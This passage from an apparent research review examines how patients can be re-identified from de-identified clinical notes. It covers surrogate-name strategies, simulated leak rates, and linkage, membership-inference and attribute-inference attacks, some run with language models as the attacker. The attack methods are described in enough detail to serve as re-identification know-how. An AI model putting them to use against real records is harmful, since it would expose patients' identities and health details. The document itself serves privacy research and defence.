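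Familiarity also helped in the French test. Six people spent about two hours each marking the identifiers they believed were real. One was a doctor at the hospital, two had developed the software, and three were researchers who knew neither the documents nor the method. The best reader, one of the developers, found half of the real identifiers, and 62% of that reader's guesses were right. Random guesses would have been right about 10% of the time. The highest agreement between any two readers was 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the leaks were not obvious.

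A reader can find a real identifier without being able to identify the patient. Nobody in the French test could name a patient using a search engine and a reverse telephone directory, although one of the outside researchers worked out which hospital had supplied the documents. Two patients could be identified, but only by someone who could search the hospital's records and had several documents about the same person.

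In *Can Physicians Recognize Their Own Patients in De-identified Notes?*, Meystre, Shen and colleagues showed 19 doctors at a veterans' hospital in Salt Lake City the discharge summaries of 86 patients who had recently stayed in the doctors' department. Surrogates replaced the identifiers that software had detected. In 188 interviews, doctors thought they recognized four of the patients, but they either gave the wrong name or could not give one.

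That result is encouraging but limited. By the rule of three, finding none among 86 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. Some of the doctors had worked in the department for only two weeks of the previous six months, so they may never have met the patients whose summaries they read. The study does not report how many real identifiers remained, so we cannot separate the effect of the surrogates from that of good detection. The doctors who thought they recognized someone cited treatments, diagnoses and scans, which surrogates leave unchanged.

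### A test with trained software

In 2019, Carrell's team tested whether software could find leaked identifiers that human readers overlook. The team played an attacker who had obtained 800 de-identified outpatient notes from a health system in Washington State. The attacker trained a new detector on half of the notes, used it to search the other half for identifiers that the original software had probably missed, and then reviewed the candidates by hand.

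The attacker correctly picked out 211 of 310 leaks (68%) but also wrongly picked 191 surrogates, so about half of the guesses were right. With software that has a recall of 94%, an attack this successful would expose 4.1% of all identifiers, compared with 1.6% at the human readers' rate and 0.6% at the rate the early work suggested. Surrogates would still raise effective recall, but to about 96% rather than above 99%.

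People reading the notes unaided could not pick out most of the leaked identifiers, but they did pick out some, and the software attack exposed the majority. These results contradict some common descriptions of the method. Ford and colleagues write that a reader cannot tell which identifiers might have leaked, and *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* makes a similar claim about the names in Stanford's notes.

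### When the protection weakens

Surrogates can hide a missed identifier only if they are of the same kind. In the French documents, all 282 telephone numbers were surrogates, but 35 of the 39 sets of initials were real, because the software almost never detected initials. Anyone who assumed that a set of initials was real would usually have been right. An average over all categories hides this difference, so the data holder should report the share of real values for each category.

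The surrogates also have to fit the rest of the note. Grouin and colleagues found that surrogate towns and hospitals protected the real ones better when both came from the same part of France. Stanford's earlier system chose surrogate names to match the patient's gender but not ethnicity. If a note says that a patient needs a Vietnamese interpreter and calls her both "Mrs. Calloway" and "Mrs. Nguyen", a reader can guess which name is real.

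Software usually shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, so a reader who learns the true date of one event from another source can work out the rest. Grouin and colleagues give the example of a legal procedure mentioned in a patient's record. If the software shifts its date too, anyone who knows the true date can calculate the shift and recover other dates that the software had found and replaced.

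### Consistent, random and Markov surrogates

The usual method gives a patient the same surrogate name throughout a note. If the software changes "Ellison" to "Calloway" six times but misses it once, the name that appears only once is probably the real one. Osborne, O'Leary and colleagues (2022), in *BRATsynthetic*, proposed varying the surrogates so that a missed name would be one of several names in the note.

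Their software can choose surrogates in three ways. The consistent strategy always repeats the first surrogate, and the random strategy draws a new one for each mention. The Markov strategy is equally likely to repeat the last surrogate or draw a new one, and is named after a process in which each step depends only on the one before. The software then scatters the repeated surrogates through the note so that a real name does not interrupt a run of identical surrogates.

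Under the random and Markov strategies, Osborne and colleagues count a note as leaking only if its missed identifiers outnumber the appearances of its most repeated surrogate. Under the consistent strategy, they count any missed identifier as a leak. The table applies these rules to a note that mentions "Ellison" seven times.

| Strategy | Surrogates for six mentions | Real mentions needed for a leak |
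|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Calloway six times | 1 |
| Random | Calloway, Price, Lund, Reyes, Okafor, Marsh | 2 |
| Markov | Calloway twice, Price once, Lund three times | 4 |

With one missed mention, the note leaks only under the consistent strategy.

The researchers simulated misses in 3,617 notes from 165 patients at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. They counted only "critical" identifiers, those that might identify a patient alone, such as the patient's name, telephone number or record number. They assumed miss rates from 0.1% to 5% and averaged the results of 1,000 simulations. At a miss rate of 0.1%, 27.1% of notes leaked with consistent surrogates and 0.1% with Markov surrogates. At 5%, the shares were 94.2% and 57.7%. (The abstract of the journal version, Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, misprints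 the 5% as 0.5%.)

### Why so many notes leaked

A miss rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but the notes contained 1,489,362 critical identifiers, or about 412 each. If misses are independent, a note with 412 identifiers leaks at least one with probability

1 − 0.999^412 = 34%.

The simulated figure was lower, at 27.1%, because the identifiers were unevenly spread. Half the notes had no more than 224, while one had 2,545. Extra identifiers in a note that would probably leak anyway add little to the number of notes that leak. If half the notes had 100 identifiers and half had 724, the average would still be 412, but the chances of a leak would be 10% and 52%, which average 31%. The uneven spread also matters at the highest miss rate, 5%, where a note with 412 identifiers would almost certainly leak but a note with 20 would have a 36% chance of leaking nothing.

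Osborne and colleagues attribute the unusually high average of 412 to a footer with the patient's name and record number on every page of the Alabama discharge summaries. A set of MIMIC discharge summaries averaged only 6.8 critical identifiers. A note with seven would have a 0.7% chance of leaking at a miss rate of 0.1%, and a 30% chance at 5%. A hospital should therefore run the calculation on its own notes before drawing conclusions from the Alabama percentages.

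Similar arithmetic shows why the Markov strategy works well at low miss rates but not at 5%. If a note mentions the patient's name 400 times, the longest run of a single surrogate is typically about nine mentions. A 1% miss rate leaves the real name in about four places, fewer than the surrogate's nine, while a 5% miss rate leaves it in about 20.

Counting by patient gives higher figures. The median patient had 985 critical identifiers across all notes, so at a miss rate of 0.1% the chance of missing at least one is 63%. With consistent surrogates, every patient with at least one missed identifier would count as exposed.

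### Doubts about the leak rule

No one tried to find the real names in the simulated notes. The percentages depend on a rule about frequency, but a reader can also use context. If a note gives a patient four surnames and one of them also appears in her email address or her husband's name, that one is probably real, even if another appears more often. The rule also assumes that the reader has no one in mind. A neighbor who suspects that the note is about Margaret Ellison would become more confident after seeing "Ellison" just once.

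The rule may be too strict for consistent surrogates, because it counts every missed identifier as exposed. Human readers in the 2020 test found only 23% of the leaked patients' names, and an odd name in a note could also belong to a relative. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates the advantage of the Markov strategy, because it assumes that readers notice every leak among consistent surrogates but use only frequency to find leaks under the Markov strategy.

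Clustered misses would reduce the advantage further. The simulation scatters misses at random, but software that misses a name in one page footer may miss it on every page. In a 40-page record, the real name would appear at least 40 times and could easily appear more often than any surrogate. Under the consistent strategy, by contrast, clustering would lower the share of notes that leak.

The program also chooses surrogates separately for each note. If the software misses "Ellison" once in each of ten notes, the name may not stand out in any of them, but a reader who can link the notes will see it recur while the surrogates change. Osborne and colleagues count a patient as exposed only if at least one note leaks by itself, so their patient-level figures leave out the risk from linking notes. They would like the program to coordinate surrogates across a patient's notes, but it does not yet.

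Some evidence comes from identifiers that real software missed. Osborne and colleagues cite a study by Simancek and Vydiswaran of 400 discharge summaries, in which the average leakage rate for names was 13.1% with random surrogates and 3.8% with Markov surrogates. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs tests with human readers, trained software and language models.

### The cost of varying surrogates

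Varied surrogates make a note harder to follow, because the patient may be Ruth Calloway in one sentence and Anna Price in the next. Osborne and colleagues tested whether this variation impairs software that extracts medical information. A modern language model fine-tuned for the task was unaffected. Its F1 score for deciding whether a condition belonged to the patient or to someone else was 0.914 on the original text, 0.918 with consistent surrogates and 0.927 with Markov surrogates.

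Older software was more sensitive to surrogates, and not only to varied ones. A program that searches for genetic and tumor markers gave different results for five of 144 documents. In one, the consistent strategy changed the hospital's abbreviation before "ER", and the program misread "ER" as estrogen receptor instead of emergency room. The researchers did not test how well software can tell whether two names refer to the same person, which is the task most likely to be harmed.

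### Current practice

TIDE 2.0, the open-source software from Posada and colleagues, extends the consistent approach by using the same surrogate for a value throughout a release, not just within one note. It calculates each surrogate from the original value and a secret key, so "Ellison" always produces the same result without the software storing a table of real and invented values.

Record numbers become other numbers of the same length, and each patient's dates shift by between three and 180 days in either direction. A new key gives every value a new surrogate, so no one can link two releases by matching their surrogates. But if a key leaks, anyone who has it can calculate the surrogate for a suspected patient's name and search the existing release for it.

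The protection also has gaps that do not depend on the key. TIDE 2.0 leaves states, countries and ages up to 89 unchanged, so a reader who knows how it works can take those details as real. It also misses some identifiers. Its recall was 88% on Stanford notes and 77% on the i2b2 2014 corpus, under a scoring rule that required the right category and a close match. It covered 99% and 95% of the identifying characters, respectively, when category was ignored. The i2b2 notes average 21 identifiers each. If the software had an independent 5% chance of missing each one, about two-thirds of the notes would contain at least one original value.

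Consistent surrogates make missed identifiers easier to notice. If 20 of a patient's notes say "Calloway" and one says "Ellison", a reader with the whole record can see the difference. Posada and colleagues confirmed that the software assigns surrogates as designed, but they did not test whether the surrogates hide missed identifiers or try to re-identify anyone from a release.

A hospital may be able to use different strategies for different identifiers. Researchers need consistent date shifts to study the course of an illness, and consistent doctors' names to compare doctors. They can usually follow a patient by study code, so the patient's name could vary without breaking that link. Most of the critical identifiers in the Alabama simulation were of this kind. Varying only those would keep much of the usefulness of TIDE 2.0's approach, but a reader would still have to work out which names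 in a note referred to the patient and which to a relative.

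## Attacks on text with few or no listed identifiers

Software that worked perfectly on Margaret Ellison's note would have produced something like this:

> [NAME], 67, came to [HOSPITAL] in 2021 with chest pain. Dr. [NAME] placed one stent. She went home to [TOWN], Ohio, three days later.

Every count described so far would be zero for this note, but it still describes a 67-year-old woman from Ohio with chest pain, one stent and a three-day stay. A neighbor who remembers her illness might recognize her. A real discharge summary would contain many more details.

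*Evaluating the disclosure risk of anonymized documents via a machine learning-based re-identification* (2024) argues that recall does not measure risk, partly because it gives every missed term the same weight. It proposes measuring risk by attacking the text with a trained program. Researchers have since tried several kinds of attack on medical text. The attacker starts with different knowledge in each test, and a successful attack does not always identify anyone, so the results can look more alarming than they are.

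| Test | What the attacker starts with | What a success gives the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Linkage | A few facts about a person, and the released records | That person's record, with everything else in it |
| Membership inference | A person's original note, and access to a trained model | Whether the model was trained on that note |
| Attribute inference | A released note, and similar notes with known answers | A likely value for a missing detail, such as the patient's neighborhood |
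| Population-weighted inference | A released text, and a list of details to look for | A direct identifier, or a set of details that very few people share |

### Linking a record to known facts

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested an attacker much like the neighbor. They used patient descriptions from MedQA, a collection of questions from the US medical licensing exam, and split each description into single claims. The attacker knew three claims about a patient, chosen at random and reworded. A search program found the closest match for each claim among the released records, then picked the record with the most matches. A language model judged how much of the original description that record revealed.

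The researchers compared several ways of protecting the descriptions. They also had a language model answer the exam questions from the protected text to see how useful the text still was.

| Protection | Right record found | Information recovered | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing identifiers | 79% | 74% | 67% |
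| GPT-4o removes private details, then paraphrases | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o guesses personal details and removes them, in three rounds | 54% | 47% | 62% |
| Synthetic text from a fine-tuned GPT-2 | n/a | 48% | 61% |
| Same, with differential privacy (ε = 1,024) | n/a | 10% | 42% |

The Azure tool scored 0.99 out of 1 on a count of identifiers, although the same tool had decided what counted as an identifier. The attack still recovered 74% of the information because the tool left the medical story intact. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker knows that a woman goes to a book club, sleeps in and recently lost her job. The attacker uses those facts to find her record, which discloses her low mood and marijuana use.

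The 74% is a share of information, not of patients. The attack recovered 85% from untouched text, so the tool reduced the leakage only slightly. Examination findings and test results made up about two-fifths of the leaks the researchers counted for the Azure tool. A hospital would want to keep these in notes used for research, and a tool that removes names and addresses is not designed to delete them.

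The attack's success also depended on which facts the attacker knew. The first three claims in a description usually gave the age, sex and main complaint, which a neighbor is more likely to know than the laboratory results that often made up the last three. The attacker found the right record in the Azure output 62% of the time with the first three claims and 82% of the time with the last three.

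In this test, the attacker links records but does not discover anyone's identity, since the attacker already knows who the target is and that the target's record is in the collection. The patients are also fictional. Exam writers give each one a distinctive set of symptoms, whereas a hospital may have thousands of similar notes about chest pain. Hospital notes are longer, though, and contain more details to match.

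The 48% for synthetic text is harder to interpret. In one example, the original patient was a 56-year-old woman with a swollen right knee after a joint replacement. The attack matched her to a synthetic 42-year-old woman with a swollen right knee, and the scoring counted "middle-aged woman" and "right knee problem" as leaks. Two patients can share those details by chance. The generator had also received the exam question and correct answer for each patient, so some resemblance was inevitable. Only a comparison with patients the generator had never seen would show how much training added to the resemblance. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully tell which details the attacker learns from the release and which the three known facts already imply.

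Differential privacy reduced the recovered information to 10%, but it also made the text useless for the exam. The language model answered 42% of the questions correctly with these descriptions and 44% with no description.

### Testing whether a note was in the training data

Membership inference attacks use a trained model's output to infer whether a particular note was in its training data. In *De-identification is not enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III to assign diagnosis codes. Their attack assumes that the attacker already has a patient's original note. The attacker removes the identifiers and submits the note to the classifier, which returns a probability for each of 50 codes. Classifiers tend to make more confident predictions on notes they were trained on, so a second program can learn to recognize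 training notes from these probabilities.

The attack had an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 4,033 shorter notes, the AUC was 0.75. It was between 0.71 and 0.74 when the classifier was trained on synthetic versions of those notes, which GPT-3.5 had written from key phrases. Replacing real notes with synthetic ones therefore gave little protection against this attack.

Sarkar and colleagues also report the attacker's advantage, which is the share of training notes that the attack flags minus the share of other notes that it wrongly flags. The highest advantage was 0.47, which an attack would reach by flagging 70% of training notes and 23% of others. But if only 8% of the patients an attacker checked were in the training data, only about one in five of the patients flagged by such an attack would be in the data.

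The design also favored the attacker. To measure the worst case, the researchers trained the attack program on the classifier's responses to its actual training and test notes, labeled by set. An outsider would have to build an imitation of the classifier from similar notes, and it might not behave the same way.

This attack reveals that a patient was in a particular dataset, which could be damaging if, for example, a clinic had trained the model only on patients with an addiction. It cannot reveal a name, because the attacker starts with the patient's note. The experiment had no comparison with identifiable notes, so it cannot show how much de-identification helped. Sarkar and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Vakili and Dalianis in which a similar attack worked about equally well on notes with real names and notes with replaced names, which is unsurprising because such an attack tests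 whether a model has seen a whole text before.

Later canary experiments by Meeus and colleagues showed that attacks are harder when the attacker sees only the synthetic text and not the model.

### Inferring neighborhood and identity from redacted notes

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Safe Harbor more directly, using real hospital notes. They collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, and removed the identifiers with Philter. They then trained small language models to predict six details from the redacted text, and tested them on patients who were not in the training data. The details were the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's ZIP code had an above-median income, and the month and year of the note.

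The models identified the patient's sex more than 99.7% of the time, which is easy in a note that says "she". Boroughs were harder.

| Information given to the model | AUC for borough (50 is guessing, 100 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 58.57 |
| De-identified note | 78.35 |
| Original note | 82.78 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the small gap between the last two rows that most of the risk comes from content that Safe Harbor allows. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks. A note that gave the patient's address would reveal the borough, so a score of only 82.78 on original notes suggests that few notes gave one or that the model made poor use of it. Philter also misses some identifiers, and a leftover street or clinic name could have helped the model predict the borough from redacted notes. The result for diagnoses avoids this second problem and shows that illness alone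 carries some information about where a patient lives, but not much.

The researchers then used the six predictions to search a patient database. The attacker keeps everyone who matches and picks one person at random. Allowing several values for a detail, such as the two most likely boroughs, raises the chance that the shortlist includes the right patient but also makes it longer. With the best settings, the chance of picking the right patient was 0.34%, about 37 times the best result from guessing the most common values (0.0091%).

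This test does try to identify a person, but it assumes that the attacker has a database listing every patient's insurance type and the month and year of each note. A voter list contains neither, so the attacker would need something close to the hospital's or an insurer's own records.

Jiang and colleagues also apply the 0.34% to the 278 million Americans in cities and warn that more than 800,000 people could be exposed. The calculation does not work, because the chance of success depends on how many people the attacker must choose from. The test covered about 17,000 patients, and the database was probably about that size, since a blind pick from 17,000 people would succeed 0.006% of the time, which is close to the baseline. In a database ten times as large, about ten times as many people would match the same six details, and the chance of picking the right one would fall to about 0.03%.

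The attack was also simple, so 0.34% is not an upper limit. It used a language model from 2018 and ignored everything in the notes that did not help predict one of the six details. A person or a more capable model could look up an unusual job or accident online. The 0.34% figure is also an average, and a patient with a rare disease may be much easier to find than most.

### Weighting details by how many people share them

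*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) scores anonymization tools by how far the details left in the text narrow down the US population, instead of weighting every detail equally.

They built each test case from a real combination of five quasi-identifiers in census survey data, chosen from a list of nine: state, sex, birth date, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. They then added one invented direct identifier, such as a name or telephone number. GPT-4.1 wrote a text containing all six details, in the form of a medical appointment, a work meeting or a conversation with a chatbot. After a tool had anonymized the text, GPT-4.1 acted as the attacker and tried to guess the details.

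The benchmark counts a person as re-identified if the attacker correctly guesses the direct identifier. Otherwise, a statistical model estimates the chance that someone who fits the correctly guessed quasi-identifiers is the right person. If the attacker recovers only a sex and a state, millions of people fit and the chance is almost zero, but adding a birth date and an occupation may leave only one or two candidates. The person counts as re-identified if the chance is above 0.2, which is equivalent to fewer than five people sharing the details.

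The table shows the share of people re-identified when the text gave the details in a standard form, in an unusual form such as slang or odd formatting, or only by implication.

| Tool | Standard form | Unusual form | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Presidio (Microsoft's open-source tool) | 41% | 77% | 30% |
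| Scrubadub (open-source tool) | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 in repeated rounds, told exactly which details to remove | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Same, given Presidio's general list of details | 56% | 84% | 26% |

When the details were in a standard form, the tools usually removed the direct identifiers, and most of the remaining risk came from quasi-identifiers. In a separate test, the texts contained nine quasi-identifiers and no direct identifiers, so a count limited to names and numbers would have been zero for every text. After Presidio processed these texts, the attacker could still re-identify 60% of the people.

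In the last two rows of the table, the same method re-identified 2% of people with the right list of details to remove and 56% with a general one. A hospital cannot write a complete list in advance for free text.

When the text stated the details outright, the Azure tool had the lowest rates of the 12 tools in the main *RAT-Bench* comparison, but in the linkage test by Xin and colleagues it left 74% of the information in place. *RAT-Bench* measures whether particular personal details remain, and the Azure tool does well partly because it deletes a lot of text, including harmless words. The linkage test also counts symptoms and test results, most of which the tool doesn't remove.

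These percentages do not apply to ordinary patients, because Krčo and colleagues included a person only if the five chosen quasi-identifiers would pick out the right individual with a probability above 0.9. They also put all the details into a short text and told the attacker which ones to look for. The attacker guessed attributes and the researchers calculated the risk of identification, but no one searched for a real person. To name someone, an attacker would need a national register that included education, occupation and marital status.

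The differences between the best tools are also uncertain because there were only 100 profiles. The 95% interval for Azure's 22% is about 15% to 31%, which includes GPT-4.1's 26%. One tool had a rate of 37% on texts with implied details, compared with 32% for the untouched texts. Deleting words is unlikely to have helped the attacker, so this difference is probably random variation.

### Scores that reward misleading the attacker

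*RAT-Bench* used GPT-4.1 as the attacker partly because newer models such as GPT-5 often refused to guess personal details. If refusals had counted as failed attacks, every tool would have looked safer without removing any more text. An attack can also fail when the information is still in the text.

Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, examined a score for how much a text reveals about a personal attribute. Let π be the probability that the attacker's model gives to the true answer before reading the text, and p the probability afterwards. The leakage score is

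(p − π) ÷ (1 − π),

with negative results counted as zero. Suppose the attribute is sex and π is 0.5. A note that says "she" might raise p to 0.95, giving a score of 0.9. If software deletes the word and no other clue remains, p stays at 0.5 and the score is zero. If the software writes "he" instead, p might fall to 0.05, and the score is again zero. But now anyone who knows that the software swaps the words can work out the patient's sex.

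The researchers tried this on the MedQA descriptions. In one version, software replaced words that reveal sex, such as "she" or "husband", with a redaction mark. In the other, it put the opposite-sex word in the same places. GPT-4o-mini then guessed each patient's sex.

| Measure | Words deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage score for sex | 0.495 | 0.241 |
| Correct guesses | 68% | 26% |
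| Separation of men from women, in either direction (0 is none, 0.5 is complete) | 0.237 | 0.320 |

Swapping scores much better than deleting on the first two privacy measures. But when Duong and colleagues told the model about the swap without changing the text, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 0.252 to 0.769, and it rated the true sex as more likely in 80% of cases.

The third measure gives a warning even without knowledge of the rule, because it counts a consistently wrong model as just as informative as a consistently right one. By this measure, the swapped text fell from first to sixth among the eight versions the researchers compared.

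The researchers built the sex swap only to expose the flaw, and no one proposes it as a way to protect patients. But some real methods are also reversible, such as shifting all of a patient's dates by the same number of days. *RAT-Bench* counts only correct guesses, so it could also reward such a method. Randomly chosen surrogates differ because no fixed rule turns them back into the original values.

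An attacker's model can also confuse one person in a text with another. In court judgments, GPT-4o-mini distinguished men from women almost perfectly for the first person named, with an AUC of 0.98. For everyone else the AUC was 0.32, worse than guessing, because the model tended to assign them the first person's sex. The AUC for both groups combined was 0.53, which looks like almost no leakage. The same could happen with a clinical note that mentions a patient, her husband and her son.

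The choice of attacker also matters, though it seldom reversed a result. Duong and colleagues used different attacker models to repeat 504 comparisons between versions of a text, and the conclusion changed in 124 of them. In 119 of these, a difference became or stopped being statistically clear, and in the other five it changed direction. A ranking of tools may therefore be fairly reliable even when the evidence for a particular difference is not.

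### The case that the practical risk is small

Ford and colleagues argue that attacks like these are unlikely to harm patients in practice. They cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data, none of them on clinical text. Researchers carried out most of these attacks, usually on public data, to show that they were possible. Only one involved data de-identified to a recognized standard, and it re-identified 0.013% of the records. As of February 2025, Ford and colleagues knew of no patient in the United Kingdom who had been re-identified or harmed through the sharing of health data for research. They also found no reports of harm from MIMIC-III, which has been widely available for years.

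This record is reassuring but incomplete. Someone who identifies a patient for blackmail or curiosity has no reason to publish the result, and the patient may never find out. The six attacks also predate the work at NYU Langone. Research on attacking text often uses public documents instead of medical records. For example, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025) uses court judgments and Wikipedia. Published attacks on clinical notes may therefore be rare partly because few people can get the notes.

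Ford and colleagues also cite a US study that found no re-identification or harm after hacks or leaks exposed more than 90 million health records from 2019 to 2021. Most of those records came from hospitals' internal servers or emails, not from de-identified research data, so the finding is weak evidence of whether de-identification works.

Their argument from controlled access is stronger. In the United Kingdom, researchers usually work with clinical text in a secure data environment, where they can use the data but cannot take it away. They must complete training and get their project approved, and both they and their employer must sign an agreement. They see only the data they need, staff can audit what they do, and someone checks their results before release. The environment can also stop them from bringing in other datasets.

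These controls would block some attacks more effectively than others. The attack by Jiang and colleagues needs an outside database of patients, which a researcher could not load into the environment. The linkage attack needs only three facts, which a researcher who knows the patient may already have. Training, audits and the threat of losing access may still discourage that researcher from looking further.

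An attacker could carry out membership inference entirely outside the environment if a researcher trained a model inside it and then published the model. Staff would need to check the model as carefully as any other result. Sarkar and colleagues advise against publishing models with full access to their probabilities when membership in the training data is sensitive.

A hospital can also reduce the number of people who read the notes. Ford and colleagues explain that researchers mostly need to see text while developing software to extract information from it. The software can then process the remaining notes, and researchers who study the results may need only a table. South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust, has developed more than 100 such programs.

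One of the review's authors works for Akrivia Health, a company that prepares mental health records for research, and the review presents the company as an example of good practice. However, Jiang and colleagues, who are much more critical of de-identification, also recommend stricter access controls for riskier data, with researchers vetted and regular audits.

The two groups differ mainly in the kind of release they have in mind. Ford and colleagues know of no de-identified clinical text from the United Kingdom that has been made public. In the United States, a hospital that meets the Safe Harbor standard can share or sell its notes without a secure environment. Those notes may not carry the low risk that Ford and colleagues describe, because that low risk depends on controls that Safe Harbor does not require.
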